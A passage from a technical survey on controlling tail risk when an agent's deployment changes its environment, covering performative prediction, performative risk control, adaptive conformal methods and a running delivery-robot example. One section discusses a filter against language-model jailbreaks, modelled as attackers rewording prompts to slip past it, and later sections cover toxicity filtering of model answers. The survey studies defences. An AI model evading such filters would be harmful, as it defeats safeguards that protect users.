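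*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models the environment's response with a distribution map, which takes a deployed model and returns the resulting distribution of data. In the paper's opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. For an agent, the map takes a policy and returns a loss distribution. An ordinary Markov decision process also gives each policy its own loss distribution, but it uses the same transition rule for every policy, whereas in a performative setting the rule changes with the policy too.

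Suppose that the delivery robot takes the short route on a share p of its trips, and that the chance of an injury on each short trip is (1 + p)%. The injury rate is then close to 1% if the robot rarely appears in the market and 2% if it always does. Damaged parcels stay at 4% of short trips. Over all trips,

mean loss = 3 − 1.6p + p²,

and, for shares up to 85%,

ES at 5% = 3 + 25p + 19.4p².

The p² terms come entirely from the pedestrians' response. If they were left out, a limit of 20 on expected shortfall would allow a share of 68%. The expected shortfall at that share is actually 29, and the largest share that meets the limit is 49%.

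Reweighting old episodes can't reveal how the environment responds to the agent, because the environment's probabilities no longer cancel out of an episode's likelihood ratio and the agent knows only its own action probabilities. Suppose the records come from a robot that chooses its route by tossing a fair coin, and they show injuries on 1.5% of short trips. Reweighting them gives an expected shortfall of 37 for always taking the short route. The true figure is 46, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

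### Stable and optimal policies

When data drift, engineers usually retrain. They find the model that does best on the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged, which means it is the best model for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce.

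The stable and optimal shares of short trips can differ, as they do when the robot minimises its mean loss without a limit. In any market, a short trip has a mean loss of 1.4 + p, which is at most 2.4, and a long trip has a mean loss of 3. Retraining therefore always recommends the short route, so the stable share is 100%, with a mean loss of 2.4. The optimal share is 80%, with a mean loss of 2.36, because taking the long route on a fifth of trips keeps pedestrians more careful on the rest. The robot would never find this improvement from its own records, which show a mean loss of 2.4 for short trips and 3 for long ones. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality cannot be refuted by the data it induces.

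The difference is small here, but it has no upper bound in general. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point is the worst choice available. In a version with one parameter θ, deploying θ produces the outcome z = 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining treats z as fixed and chooses θ = z, which is 0.8 times the previous value, so repeated retraining ends at θ = 0 with a loss of 0. But the actual loss from deploying θ is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ². Deploying θ = 10 would therefore produce a gain of 30, and a wider range of θ would allow a larger gain.

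Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the model's parameters and the environment reacts weakly enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Even when retraining converges, that is no evidence that the result is good. In the example with z = 0.8θ, retraining would converge with any coefficient below 1 in place of 0.8, but if the coefficient is between 0.5 and 1, as it is here, retraining converges to the worst point.

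An optimal model has a different drawback, since it may improve its score by steering the environment. Perdomo and colleagues consider a forecaster whose predictions shift the probability of the event it forecasts. Suppose the event has a 70% probability without a forecast, and a forecast x percentage points above 50% adds x/10 points. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which is also the true probability once the forecast is public. The optimal forecast is 75%, although it raises the true probability to only 72.5%. The forecaster exaggerates because a higher forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

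The distinction between stable and optimal policies matters less for safety when losses are limited. A policy that is stable under a limit meets that limit in the environment it produces, even if another permitted policy would earn more reward. The danger is that policies deployed before retraining settles can exceed the limit. For example, with a limit of 20, retraining the robot from a share of 10% leads to a share of 63%, at which the expected shortfall is 26.5.

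### How far a response can move expected shortfall

To control those early deployments, the designer needs a bound on how strongly the environment can react. Perdomo and colleagues measure reactions with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For losses, this is the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1.

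A bound on expected shortfall follows directly. Expected shortfall is the average of the quantiles in the worst fraction ε, so

change in ES ≤ (1/ε) × (total gap between the quantiles in the tail) ≤ w/ε,

where w is the Wasserstein distance. The mean is the average of all the quantiles, so it can change by at most w.

In the earlier example, the short route's injury rate rises from 1% to 2%. This moves one percentage point of probability from a loss of 0 to a loss of 100, so w = 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is also the rise in the mean. At ε = 5%, the bound on the rise in expected shortfall is 1/0.05 = 20, and the actual rise, from 28 to 46, is 18. With trips sorted from worst to best, the loss rises from 10 to 100 in the second percentage point and from 0 to 10 in the sixth. The sixth lies outside the worst 5%, so only 0.9 of w counts, and the rise is 2 below the bound. At ε = 6%, all of w counts,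 and the rise equals the bound of 16.7.

w can be large even when the mean loss doesn't change. If a guaranteed loss of 10 becomes an equal chance of losing 0 or 20, the mean stays at 10, but w is 10 and the expected shortfall at 5% doubles to 20.

Other versions of the Wasserstein distance have smaller factors. The u-Wasserstein distance averages the u-th powers of the gaps and takes the u-th root, and its factor is 1/ε^(1/u). The factor at ε = 5% is therefore 20 for u = 1 and 4.5 for u = 2. As u grows without limit, the distance becomes the largest gap and the factor becomes 1. Which version gives the best bound depends on the kind of response:

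| Response | u = 1 | u = 2 | Largest gap | Actual rise in ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate rises from 1% to 2% | 20 | 40.5 | 90 | 18 |
| Every loss rises by 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |

The bound from the largest gap was used earlier for controllers whose losses change gradually. For rare accidents, the bound from the ordinary distance, which has a factor of 1/ε, is the best of the three.

### Performative Risk Control

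*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bound to calibrate a system while the environment responds to it. The distribution depends on an adjustable threshold, where a higher threshold means more caution. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to expected shortfall, but for a fixed distribution.

The procedure starts at a threshold so cautious that the loss is zero, and relaxes it in steps. In each round the designer deploys the current threshold, records n cases, and works out from them what every lower threshold would have cost. The next threshold is the lowest for which

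risk on the recorded cases + confidence width + τ × (size of the step) ≤ limit.

The confidence width allows for sampling error. The last term guards against the environment's response and makes large steps harder to approve. The designer chooses τ, which must be at least the true rate at which the response can raise the risk. The procedure stops when a step falls below a minimum size, which depends on how far below the limit the designer is willing to end up.

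Let γ be the sensitivity of the environment: changing the deployed threshold by x moves the loss distribution, at any threshold used to evaluate it, by a Wasserstein distance of at most γx. For a limit on the mean, τ must be at least γ. For a limit on expected shortfall, the condition is

τ ≥ γ/ε.

Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold deployed meets the limit in the environment it produces. The last threshold also comes within the chosen distance of the limit, so the procedure doesn't end up needlessly cautious. The theorem also requires that the loss is continuous in the threshold and never increases with more caution.

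The proof compares the new threshold's risk in the old and new environments. In the old environment, this risk is below the limit by at least τ times the step, provided that the confidence width covers the sampling error. Moving to the new environment adds at most γ/ε times the step. Since τ is at least γ/ε, the risk is still at most the limit. Li and colleagues divide δ among the largest possible number of rounds, so that the chance of any failure stays below δ.

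For the robot, the share of short trips plays the part of the threshold, with smaller shares being more cautious. Its sensitivity is 1, since moving from never visiting the market to always visiting it adds one percentage point of injuries at a loss of 100. At ε = 5%, τ must therefore be at least 20. The robot has no setting without losses, but the proof uses the safest setting only to keep the first deployment within the limit, and a share of 10% also does that. Ignoring sampling error, a limit of 20 gives:

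| Deployment | Share with τ = 20 | True ES | Share with τ = 0 | True ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.7 | 10.0% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 40.5% | 16.3 | 63.1% | 26.5 |
| 3 | 47.5% | 19.2 | 45.6% | 18.5 |
| 4 | 48.9% | 19.9 | 50.2% | 20.4 |

Both columns approach 49.2%, the share at which the expected shortfall is exactly 20. Without the guard, the procedure amounts to ordinary retraining, and the robot exceeds the limit on every second deployment, by less each time. With the guard, it approaches the limit from below.

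Because of sampling error, the procedure needs many trips when injuries are rare. Suppose the designer wants to finish within 5 of the limit and allots 2 of that to twice the confidence width. The smallest step is then (5 − 2)/(2 × 20) = 7.5 percentage points, so there can be 12 rounds. By a normal approximation, keeping the width at 1 with δ = 5% requires about 230,000 trips in a round near the limit, which would include about 1,700 injuries.

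### The credit-scoring experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public data set of about 150,000 borrowers. A statistical model predicts each applicant's risk of falling seriously behind on payments. The system automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk is low enough and sends the others to a human reviewer. A higher threshold means fewer automatic acceptances. Applicants respond by making themselves look safer. In the simulation, anyone who can get below the cut-off by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 does so, without changing their true chance of falling behind.

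The first experiment limited a mean, the share of applicants who were accepted automatically and then fell behind on payments. The researchers balanced the data so that bad borrowers were common, and set the limit to 30%, with 2,000 cases per round and δ = 10%. They calculated that γ was at most 1.38 by multiplying the share of bad borrowers (43.2%) by the maximum density of those borrowers' predicted risks (3.20). With τ above 1.38, the final risk was below the limit and within the chosen distance of it.

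Some smaller guards also worked. At τ = 1 almost no run ended outside the target range, and the failure rate did not rise above 10% until τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. Li and colleagues say this is because their calculation of γ allows for the strongest possible reaction at every threshold. The guarantee still requires the larger guard, so a designer who chose τ = 0.5 because it worked in one simulation would have no guarantee.

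The second experiment limited expected shortfall at ε = 10%. It used the unbalanced data, in which 6.4% of borrowers fall behind, and assigned each of those borrowers a random loss between 0 and 1. Because most borrowers cause no loss, the researchers raised the number of cases per round to 10,000. The sensitivity γ was at most 0.064 × 3.20 = 0.205, so the theorem required τ to be at least 2.05. The final expected shortfall stayed between 0.13 and the limit of 0.25 in the reported runs.

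This is a weak test of tail control. Only 6.4% of borrowers can cause a loss, so expected shortfall at 10% is ten times the mean loss, and limiting it to 0.25 was the same as limiting the mean to 0.025. Accepting every applicant would have given an expected shortfall of 0.064 × 0.5/0.10 = 0.32, so the limit wasn't far below the worst possible result. In both experiments, the response followed a rule that the researchers had written, which is why they could calculate γ. Real applicants might find better ways of looking safe, or tell each other which ones work.

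### When the assumptions fail

Outside a simulation, γ is unknown. Li and colleagues suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem and choosing a τ above it. The designer could also measure the response by deploying several settings, as Miller and colleagues do to fit a model of the distribution map before optimising within it. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 short trips at a share of 20% and another 10,000 at 60%. The injury rates should be 1.2% and 1.6%, which implies a γ of 1. But chance variation in the counts gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.4, so a cautious designer would have to allow for a γ of 1.8 and set τ to 36. The trips would cause about 280 injuries, and the designer still wouldn't know how pedestrians behave at shares above 60%.

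The environment may also respond suddenly. Suppose the injury rate stays at 1% until the share passes 45% and then jumps to 2%, perhaps because pedestrians stop noticing the robot when it is there nearly half the time. No finite γ describes this, because even an arbitrarily small step across 45% changes the loss distribution by a fixed amount. With τ = 20, the robot goes from a share of 10% to 42% and then to 57%. The expected shortfall at the new share, estimated from the second deployment's records, is 17, but the true figure is 28. Adversarial online control does not assume a gradual response because it corrects the agent after each observed loss, but this means it reacts only after losses have occurred.

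The distribution map also assumes that deploying the same policy twice gives the same distribution, as if pedestrians adapted at once. If they take months to change their habits, a designer who collects the next data after a week sees pedestrians who are still as careful as before. Each step's guard covers only the response to that step, so several quick steps can build up a delayed response that no single guard covers.

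A lender can easily find a fully safe setting by sending every application to a human reviewer. Such a setting can be harder to find for an agent, because even switching it off can do harm, as when a robot that carries medicine stays at the depot. If losses at the most cautious setting are so close to the limit that adding the confidence width exceeds it, the procedure can't begin.

Li and colleagues also rely on having every borrower's predicted risk and eventual outcome, which lets them work out what any other cut-off would have cost. A robot's records contain only the route it took, so to evaluate a larger share of short trips, the designer has to reweight the short trips on record. This is impossible if the robot started by always taking the long route.

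### Chance constraints that the agent's decision affects

In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) limit how often the loss exceeds a threshold c when the environment depends on the decision. They look for a self-consistent decision, which is the best one that meets this limit under the distribution it produces. Their method needs no model of how the environment responds. It collects N samples under the current decision, finds the best decision that would have met the threshold in every sample, deploys it and repeats.

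For a convex problem with a fixed distribution, a known theorem gives the number of samples needed to ensure with 95% confidence that violations have probability at most 5%. A decision with one adjustable number needs 59 samples, and one with ten needs 311. In the performative setting, however, this guarantee applies to the distribution that the previous decision produced. Zhu and Han assume that changing the decision by x changes the probability of a violation by at most some constant times x. The new decision's violation rate can therefore exceed 5% by up to that constant times the size of the change, and their method does not prevent this. They prove that the decisions converge with probability 1 to the only self-consistent one if the response is weak enough for each round to shrink the distance between any two starting decisions. The number of samples per round needs to grow only logarithmically.

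Like any chance constraint, this one ignores how large the losses above c are.

Zhu and Han's case study is a filter that protects a language model from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model break its rules. Attackers reword their prompts whenever the filter improves. In the simulation, the filter and the prompts settled into a stable configuration. But the sign in the formula for the attackers' response, as printed, makes them move their prompts in the direction that is easier to classify correctly. Real attackers try to make their prompts harder to classify, so the simulation's stability is little evidence of what would happen with them.

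### Weighting the tail in the objective

A designer can also put a price on tail risk. Kurbucz (2026), in *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, minimises

mean loss + a × ES,

where both terms refer to the distribution that the decision produces. Such a weighted average of quantiles, with the largest weights on the worst ones, is a spectral risk measure. In the experiments a is 0.7 and ε is 5%.

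The method needs a simulator that can sample losses for any decision. It samples many different decisions once each and fits a statistical model of how the centre and spread of the uncertain quantities change with the decision. It then takes the differences between the samples and the fitted centres, rescales them by the fitted spread, and uses them as scenarios for every decision. This pools the data, whereas estimating the tail separately at each decision would use only about one sample in twenty. The method then searches the model for promising decisions and refines them with the simulator.

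Errors in the model can be multiplied by up to 1 + a/ε in the objective, which is 15 here. The 1 comes from the mean and a/ε comes from the tail. If the loss changes by at most one unit per unit change in the uncertain quantities, a Wasserstein error of 0.1 in the model can make the chosen decision up to 3 worse than the best one, because the error can make the chosen decision look 1.5 better than it is and the best one look 1.5 worse.

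On 60 random problems with known solutions, Kurbucz's method had an average regret of 11.8%, compared with 22.3% to 42.3% for five alternatives. Regret here is a normalised measure of how far a decision falls short of the best known one. On problems set aside until the method was final, the method did only about as well as local refinement alone. The fitted model can't represent a tail that gets heavier as the decision changes, although the later refinement can partly correct for this.

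None of this limits the tail. A large reduction in mean loss can still justify a large expected shortfall, and the penalty a needed to keep the shortfall below a given limit depends on how the environment responds. For the robot, the best share is zero whenever a is above 0.064. For the best share to be exactly the permitted 49%, a would have to be about 0.014.

### Guarding against a wrong model of the response

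Robust methods allow for errors in the distribution map itself. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a nominal map, which is the designer's best guess, and consider every map whose distributions have a KL divergence of at most ρ from it. They then choose the model with the lowest worst-case mean loss. For a given decision, that worst case is

the minimum over h > 0 of { h × ln E[e^(L/h)] + hρ },

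where E is the mean under the nominal map. The true mean loss is never higher than this, provided that the true map is among those considered.

Suppose the designer ignores the pedestrians' response and guesses that always taking the short route gives an injury rate of 1%. The true rate of 2% has a divergence of 0.0039 from this guess. Setting ρ to that value gives a worst-case mean of 2.41, just above the true mean of 2.4. But the designer would have to know the size of the response to choose this ρ. A smaller ρ could exclude the true rate and invalidate the bound, and a larger one makes the decision more cautious than necessary.

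Xue and Sun's criterion is a mean, so it doesn't limit expected shortfall. A designer could apply the same worst-case method to expected shortfall. At ρ = 0.0039 the worst-case expected shortfall at 5% is 46, which is also the true value, and at ρ = 0.01 it is about 59. For heavy-tailed losses the method gives no finite bound, because the mean of e^(L/h) is infinite for every h. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorem that a KL limit doesn't bound the mean of such a loss.

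In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine worst-case optimisation with retraining. In each round, they minimise the worst mean loss over a set of plausible distributions around the reference distribution for the previous decision. They prove that this converges to a stable point under conditions like those for ordinary retraining. Their example is an institutional investor whose trades move prices, a kind of feedback that a shared loss limit can strengthen. Their method also guards only against a high mean loss, and the stable decision it reaches may not be optimal.

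### Performative reinforcement learning

The work so far concerns single decisions. Performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends it to Markov decision processes whose transition rule and rewards both depend on the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) mentions autonomous vehicles that change how pedestrians behave, which is the robot's situation. Methods before that paper all retrain until they reach a stable policy. One version, by Rank and colleagues (2024), lets the environment adjust gradually to each new policy, which is more realistic for pedestrians. Another covers several agents that compete in the same environment.

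Chen and Huang aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm makes small changes to the policy in opposite directions, deploys both versions and compares their results. Each version runs in the environment it produces, so the comparison includes the environment's response, whereas retraining would compare both in the same old environment. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets close to an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that the agent visits every state often enough. It also requires the reward to include a bonus for random behaviour that is large relative to the environment's response, and the policy the algorithm finds is optimal for the reward with this bonus.

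The objective is again an expected return, and none of these methods constrains the tail. Chen and Huang's comparisons would in principle also work for expected shortfall, but they would need far more data. The robot's expected shortfall at 5% differs by about 0.9 between a 48% and a 50% share of short trips. The designer would need nearly 300,000 trips with each version for that difference to be twice its standard error. One of the two versions also takes more risk than the current policy, so an agent already close to its limit may exceed it just by running the comparison.

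## Correcting the limit after each observed loss

Performative Risk Control requires a bound on how strongly the environment can respond, which the designer rarely knows. Another family of methods assumes nothing about the response. The agent acts, observes its loss, and becomes more cautious if the loss was high or bolder if it was low. If pedestrians become careless, whether suddenly or after months, injuries become more frequent and the corrections move the robot back towards the long route.

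### Corrections that control an average

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed such a method for forecasts. A forecaster gives a range for tomorrow's value and wants the range to miss 10% of the time in the long run. The method adjusts a single number a, the miss rate that the forecaster aims for when setting the range:

next a = a + step × (10% − miss),

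where "miss" is 1 if the value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step of 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. A lower a means a wider range. Once a drops below 0, the range covers every possible value and can't miss, so a rises again.

This keeps *a* between −0.005 and 1.005. Over N rounds, the total change in *a* is the step times (10% × N − the number of misses). That change can't be much more than 1, so the miss rate must approach 10%. If *a* starts at 10%, the miss rate is within 181/N of the target, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. The proof holds for any sequence of data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive ranges did well on all 12. Ranges that kept *a* fixed failed clearly on four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

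Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same rule directly to decisions. The agent has an adjustable setting, where a higher setting is bolder, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. After each round

next setting = setting + step × (target − loss).

They assume that a safe setting exists, and that the average loss is at or below the target once the agent has stayed at or below that setting for K rounds. The average loss after N rounds is then at most

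target + ((first setting − safe setting) / step + K) / N.

If the first setting is 1, the safe one is 0, the step is 0.05 and K is 1, the last term is 21/N.

Meeting a target on average does not rule out a single serious failure, as one of their tests shows. A simulated robot crossed a square among pedestrians recorded on video, and the controller adjusted how much weight the robot gave to avoiding people. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At the lowest learning rate, the average distance was 3.3 metres, but the robot hit somebody. At three higher rates it hit nobody, and its closest approaches were between 1.1 and 1.3 metres.

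### Why expected shortfall needs a threshold

These proofs add up the losses of separate rounds. The expected shortfall of a record isn't a sum of per-round losses, because whether a loss belongs to the worst fraction ε depends on all the other losses.

Averaging the expected shortfalls of shorter periods doesn't help, because the average can understate the expected shortfall of all trips together, as it did when the robot kept switching routes. For example, if a robot loses nothing on 19 days out of 20 and loses 100 on every trip on the twentieth, its daily expected shortfall at ε = 5% averages 5, but the expected shortfall of the whole record is 100.

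The score used to extend Conformal Policy Control to expected shortfall, t + (L − t)+/ε, can also get around this problem. A designer could choose the threshold t in advance and apply Conformal Decision Theory to the score, which would be safe but might be far too cautious. For the delivery robot in its original market, with a limit of 20 at ε = 5%, a threshold of 3 again allows the true maximum of 68% short trips, but a threshold of 10 allows only 56%. At a threshold of 0, even the long route has a score of 60, so no policy meets the limit. The agent therefore has to learn a good threshold as it goes along.

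### Rockafellar–Uryasev Conformal Inference

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, do this by extending the game between the agent and its environment. In each round the agent picks a setting and also a threshold t. An opponent who knows the setting and the whole record then decides what loss each setting would bring. The agent incurs the loss L for its setting and records a charge of

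t + (L − t)+ / ε.

Call the total charge minus the total under the best fixed threshold the regret. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the best fixed threshold gives an average charge equal to the record's expected shortfall, so

ES of the record = average charge − regret / N.

The agent can keep this close to the limit c by keeping the average charge close to c and the regret small compared with N. It makes one update for each purpose:

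- The outer update lowers the setting by step × (charge − c), or raises it if the charge is below c.
- The inner update picks the threshold that would have given the lowest total charge so far, plus a penalty for distance from the middle of the loss range. The penalty stops the threshold from jumping about after a few observations. It grows more slowly than the record, so the data eventually dominate.

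The inner update is a standard online-learning algorithm, AdaGrad-FTRL, which sets its own step size.

In this example, losses lie between 0 and 1, ε = 15%, the limit is 0.1, the step is 0.05 and the first threshold is 0.5. If the first loss is 0.8, the charge is 0.5 + 0.3/0.15 = 2.5, so the setting falls by 0.12 and the threshold rises to 0.8. If the first loss is 0, the charge equals the threshold, 0.5. This still exceeds the limit, so the setting falls by 0.02, and the threshold drops to 0.41. After seven losses of 0, the threshold is 0, and each further loss of 0 raises the setting by 0.005.

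Unlike Performative Risk Control, the method uses only the loss that actually occurred.

### How many rounds the guarantee takes

Chen and colleagues prove that after N rounds the expected shortfall of the record is at most

c + a constant / √N.

This holds for every sequence of bounded losses, even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the agent's setting, so it doesn't require assuming that responses are gradual or immediate.

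The outer part of the proof again sums the updates, which shows that the total charge exceeds cN by exactly (first setting − last setting)/step. If the last setting is within the normal range, this excess is at most a constant. If it is below the range, the agent has been using its fallback, which by assumption has the smallest possible loss, here 0. Using the fallback adds no new loss, but it can multiply the earlier excess over the limit by up to 1/ε, because the worst fraction of a longer record includes more of the old losses.

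For losses between 0 and 1 and ε up to 50%, the theorem on the average charge has the leading constant

((1 − ε)/ε) × (3/4 + 1/(4ε)).

Dividing the constant by 0.1 and squaring gives the number of rounds after which the leading term is below 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible loss:

| Tail fraction ε | Leading constant | Rounds for a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.7 | 19,000 |
| 5% | 109 | 1.2 million |
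| 1% | 2,550 | 650 million |

The bound also includes smaller terms, which add about 0.01 after 19,000 rounds when ε = 15%, the first setting is 1 and the step is 0.05. For small ε, the constant grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the tail fraction requires about 16 times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

These constants bound the average charge, but the record's expected shortfall can be higher if the regret is negative. Chen and colleagues add an allowance for this, which raises the constant at ε = 15% to 17.9. But the allowance isn't needed for the counts in the table, because an intermediate step of their proof bounds the expected shortfall directly, with constants of 9.4 at 15% and 2,475 at 1%.

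These are all worst-case figures, and convergence should be much faster in a non-adversarial environment. Chen and colleagues show that for any way of choosing thresholds, some sequence of losses produces a regret of at least about 4√N at ε = 1%. Their own method guarantees a regret of at most 74√N. A designer who knows the number of rounds in advance can use a different rule that attains the lower bound.

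The gap is also proportional to the range of losses. For the robot, whose losses go up to 100, a gap of 0.1 times the range means an expected shortfall 10 above the limit. The robot would need about 30 million trips to guarantee a gap of at most 2 at ε = 5%.

### A fixed cut-off for toxic answers

The experiments compare this method with a cut-off that never changes. For language models, the fixed cut-off comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes several answers to a prompt, an automatic scorer rates their toxicity, and the system discards every answer that scores above the cut-off. If none remains, the system gives no response. The loss for a prompt is the highest toxicity that human raters give to any remaining answer, so raising the cut-off never lowers the loss.

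To choose the cut-off, the designer collects human ratings for n prompts. For each possible cut-off, the designer calculates the sample's expected shortfall and adds a margin. With 95% confidence, the margin is

1.645 × (standard deviation of max(L, v)) / (ε√n),

where v is the sample's value at risk. The chosen cut-off is the highest one for which it and every lower cut-off stay within the limit. As n grows, the probability that the true expected shortfall meets the limit approaches at least 95%. The automatic scorer needn't agree with the human raters, although a poor scorer makes the system discard more good answers.

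In tests on 10,000 prompts with answers from LLaMA 2 7B, the method kept expected shortfall within the limit at ε = 50%, 25% and 10%. So did two alternatives with finite-sample guarantees, but they were more cautious and had to draw more answers before finding an acceptable one. One of them, which uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, has to treat about 18% of the tail as having the largest possible loss when there are 6,000 rated prompts and ε = 10%. The newer margin avoids this by estimating the spread from the sample, so, like the bootstrap, it makes no allowance for catastrophes missing from the sample.

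The guarantee also requires future prompts to follow the same distribution as the rated ones. *Conformal Risk Training* similarly requires exchangeable losses that never increase with more caution. Users who change their prompts in response to the filter would break either guarantee.

### The toxicity and portfolio experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the adaptive method on answers from Llama 3.2-3B, with a limit of 0.1 at ε = 15%. They had no human ratings for these answers. As in the 2025 tests, they took the "human" scores from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity model, and the "machine" scores from a copy of Detoxify that they had retrained on a biased part of its data. In one run the mix of answers stayed the same, in another it became steadily more toxic, and in a third its toxicity also jumped up and down.

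Excluding the first 100 rounds, the adaptive method brought the expected shortfall close to 0.1 in all three runs. In the two changing runs, it lowered the cut-off over time. The fixed cut-off, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, was so low that expected shortfall stayed far below the limit. Since the fixed cut-off also met the limit, the adaptive method made the model more useful but no safer in this test. The toxicity followed a schedule that ignored the agent's setting, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's strongest case, in which an opponent sees the setting first.

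The second experiment used real market data from 1991 to 2025. Each day the agent divided its money between the S&P 500 share index and ten-year US government bonds. The limit allowed an average loss of at most 1% on the worst 15% of days. The expected shortfall over the latest 180 days rose modestly in crises such as 2008 and 2020 but stayed near the limit on average. The agent cut its holding of shares after losses and rebuilt it in calmer years.

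The comparison portfolio kept a fixed share in stocks and met the limit over the first 1,000 days. Over the full period, its expected shortfall rose and fell sharply with the market. The account of 1991–2001 is inconsistent. The fixed share is described as overly cautious in the main text, but in the appendix its expected shortfall eventually exceeds the limit.

The theorem can't explain the good results here. Over the full period of about 8,800 trading days, it guarantees only that the gap is at most about 15% of the range of possible losses. Even if daily results could only range from a 10% loss to a 10% gain, that would allow a gap of about 3 percentage points, three times the limit. Bonds can also lose money, so the agent's safest setting was not the harmless fallback the proof assumes.

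### Long-run records and single episodes

The guarantee here applies to the record of losses already observed, whereas the earlier guarantees applied to the loss distribution of the next episode or of a chosen policy. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the corresponding guarantee of adaptive conformal inference weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Suppose that a language model gives 10,000 answers, of which 150 are as toxic as possible, with a loss of 1 each, and the rest are harmless. At ε = 15%, the expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1,500 answers, which is 150/1,500 = 0.1. This meets the limit even if all 150 toxic answers went to the same small group of users.

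An agent can go many rounds without a catastrophe even when one is possible, just as it can pass a test, and here those rounds also make it act more boldly. With the numbers used above, 200 rounds without a catastrophe are enough to raise the setting from 0 to 1, so the agent spends nearly all the time before its first catastrophe at the boldest setting.

In the robot example, the correction comes only after an injury. Suppose the robot's losses are divided by 100 to put them between 0 and 1, with ε = 5%, a limit of 0.2, a step of 0.05 and a threshold that has settled at 0.03. An injury then produces a charge of 0.03 + 0.97/0.05 = 19.4 and lowers the probability of the short route by 96 percentage points. Each trip without damage raises the probability by 0.85 points, so it takes about 113 such trips to return to its earlier level. The sharp drop protects pedestrians if one injury is a sign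 that more are likely. If injuries are independent, the short route is no more dangerous after an injury than before, and the drop only limits how often the robot takes it.

The theorem assumes that the fallback has the smallest possible loss, but the robot's fallback, the long route, always has a loss of 3, while the short route usually has a loss of 0. The designer can repair this by counting every loss below 3 as 3, which never lowers expected shortfall. No such repair works if the fallback is dangerous. Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe decision may not exist outside forecasting. In their pedestrian test, a rival method sometimes found no safe path and stopped the robot, and people then walked into it.

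The agent must also learn its loss before it can react. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems whose feedback arrives late or never, such as online advertising, where a purchase may come up to a month after the advertisement. A system with limited memory can't track every pending result, so the paper jointly designs a rule for choosing which results to track and a rule for making decisions. Its guarantee again applies to long-run average risk.

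### Losses that nothing can offset

A long-run guarantee lets low losses in some rounds offset high losses in others. Over 10,000 rounds, one loss of 1 adds only 0.002 to the expected shortfall at ε = 5% if all other losses are 0. But some losses can't be offset this way. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

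For such losses, it isn't enough for the average excess to shrink towards zero. If the chance of catastrophe in each of N rounds is 1/√N, it approaches zero as N grows. But with 10,000 rounds it is still 1% per round, which makes surviving them all practically impossible. Keeping the total risk at 1% would require a risk of about one in a million per round. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and requires the total regret, not just its average, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

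An agent can't generally achieve this through its own trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either consult a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the regret and the rate of questions of the paper's algorithm both approach zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works if the agent meets enough situations close to those it already handles well. If every situation is far from them, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are beneficial.

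## How a loss limit changes the agent's choices and the market around it

Every loss limit still permits some losses, and an agent that optimises will choose which ones to accept. It saves most by accepting those that are most expensive to avoid. Basak and Shapiro worked this out for an investor with a value-at-risk limit in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001).

### The losses that cost most to avoid

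Their investor maximises the mean utility of wealth at a fixed future date, where each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. The market is complete, which means that for any state of the economy, the investor can buy a claim that pays only in that state. A claim that pays in a crash costs more than its probability alone would justify, because most people are short of money then. The limit requires final wealth to be above a floor with probability at least 1 − ε.

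An example with three states shows the effect:

| State | Probability | Price today of 1 paid in that state |
|---|---|---|
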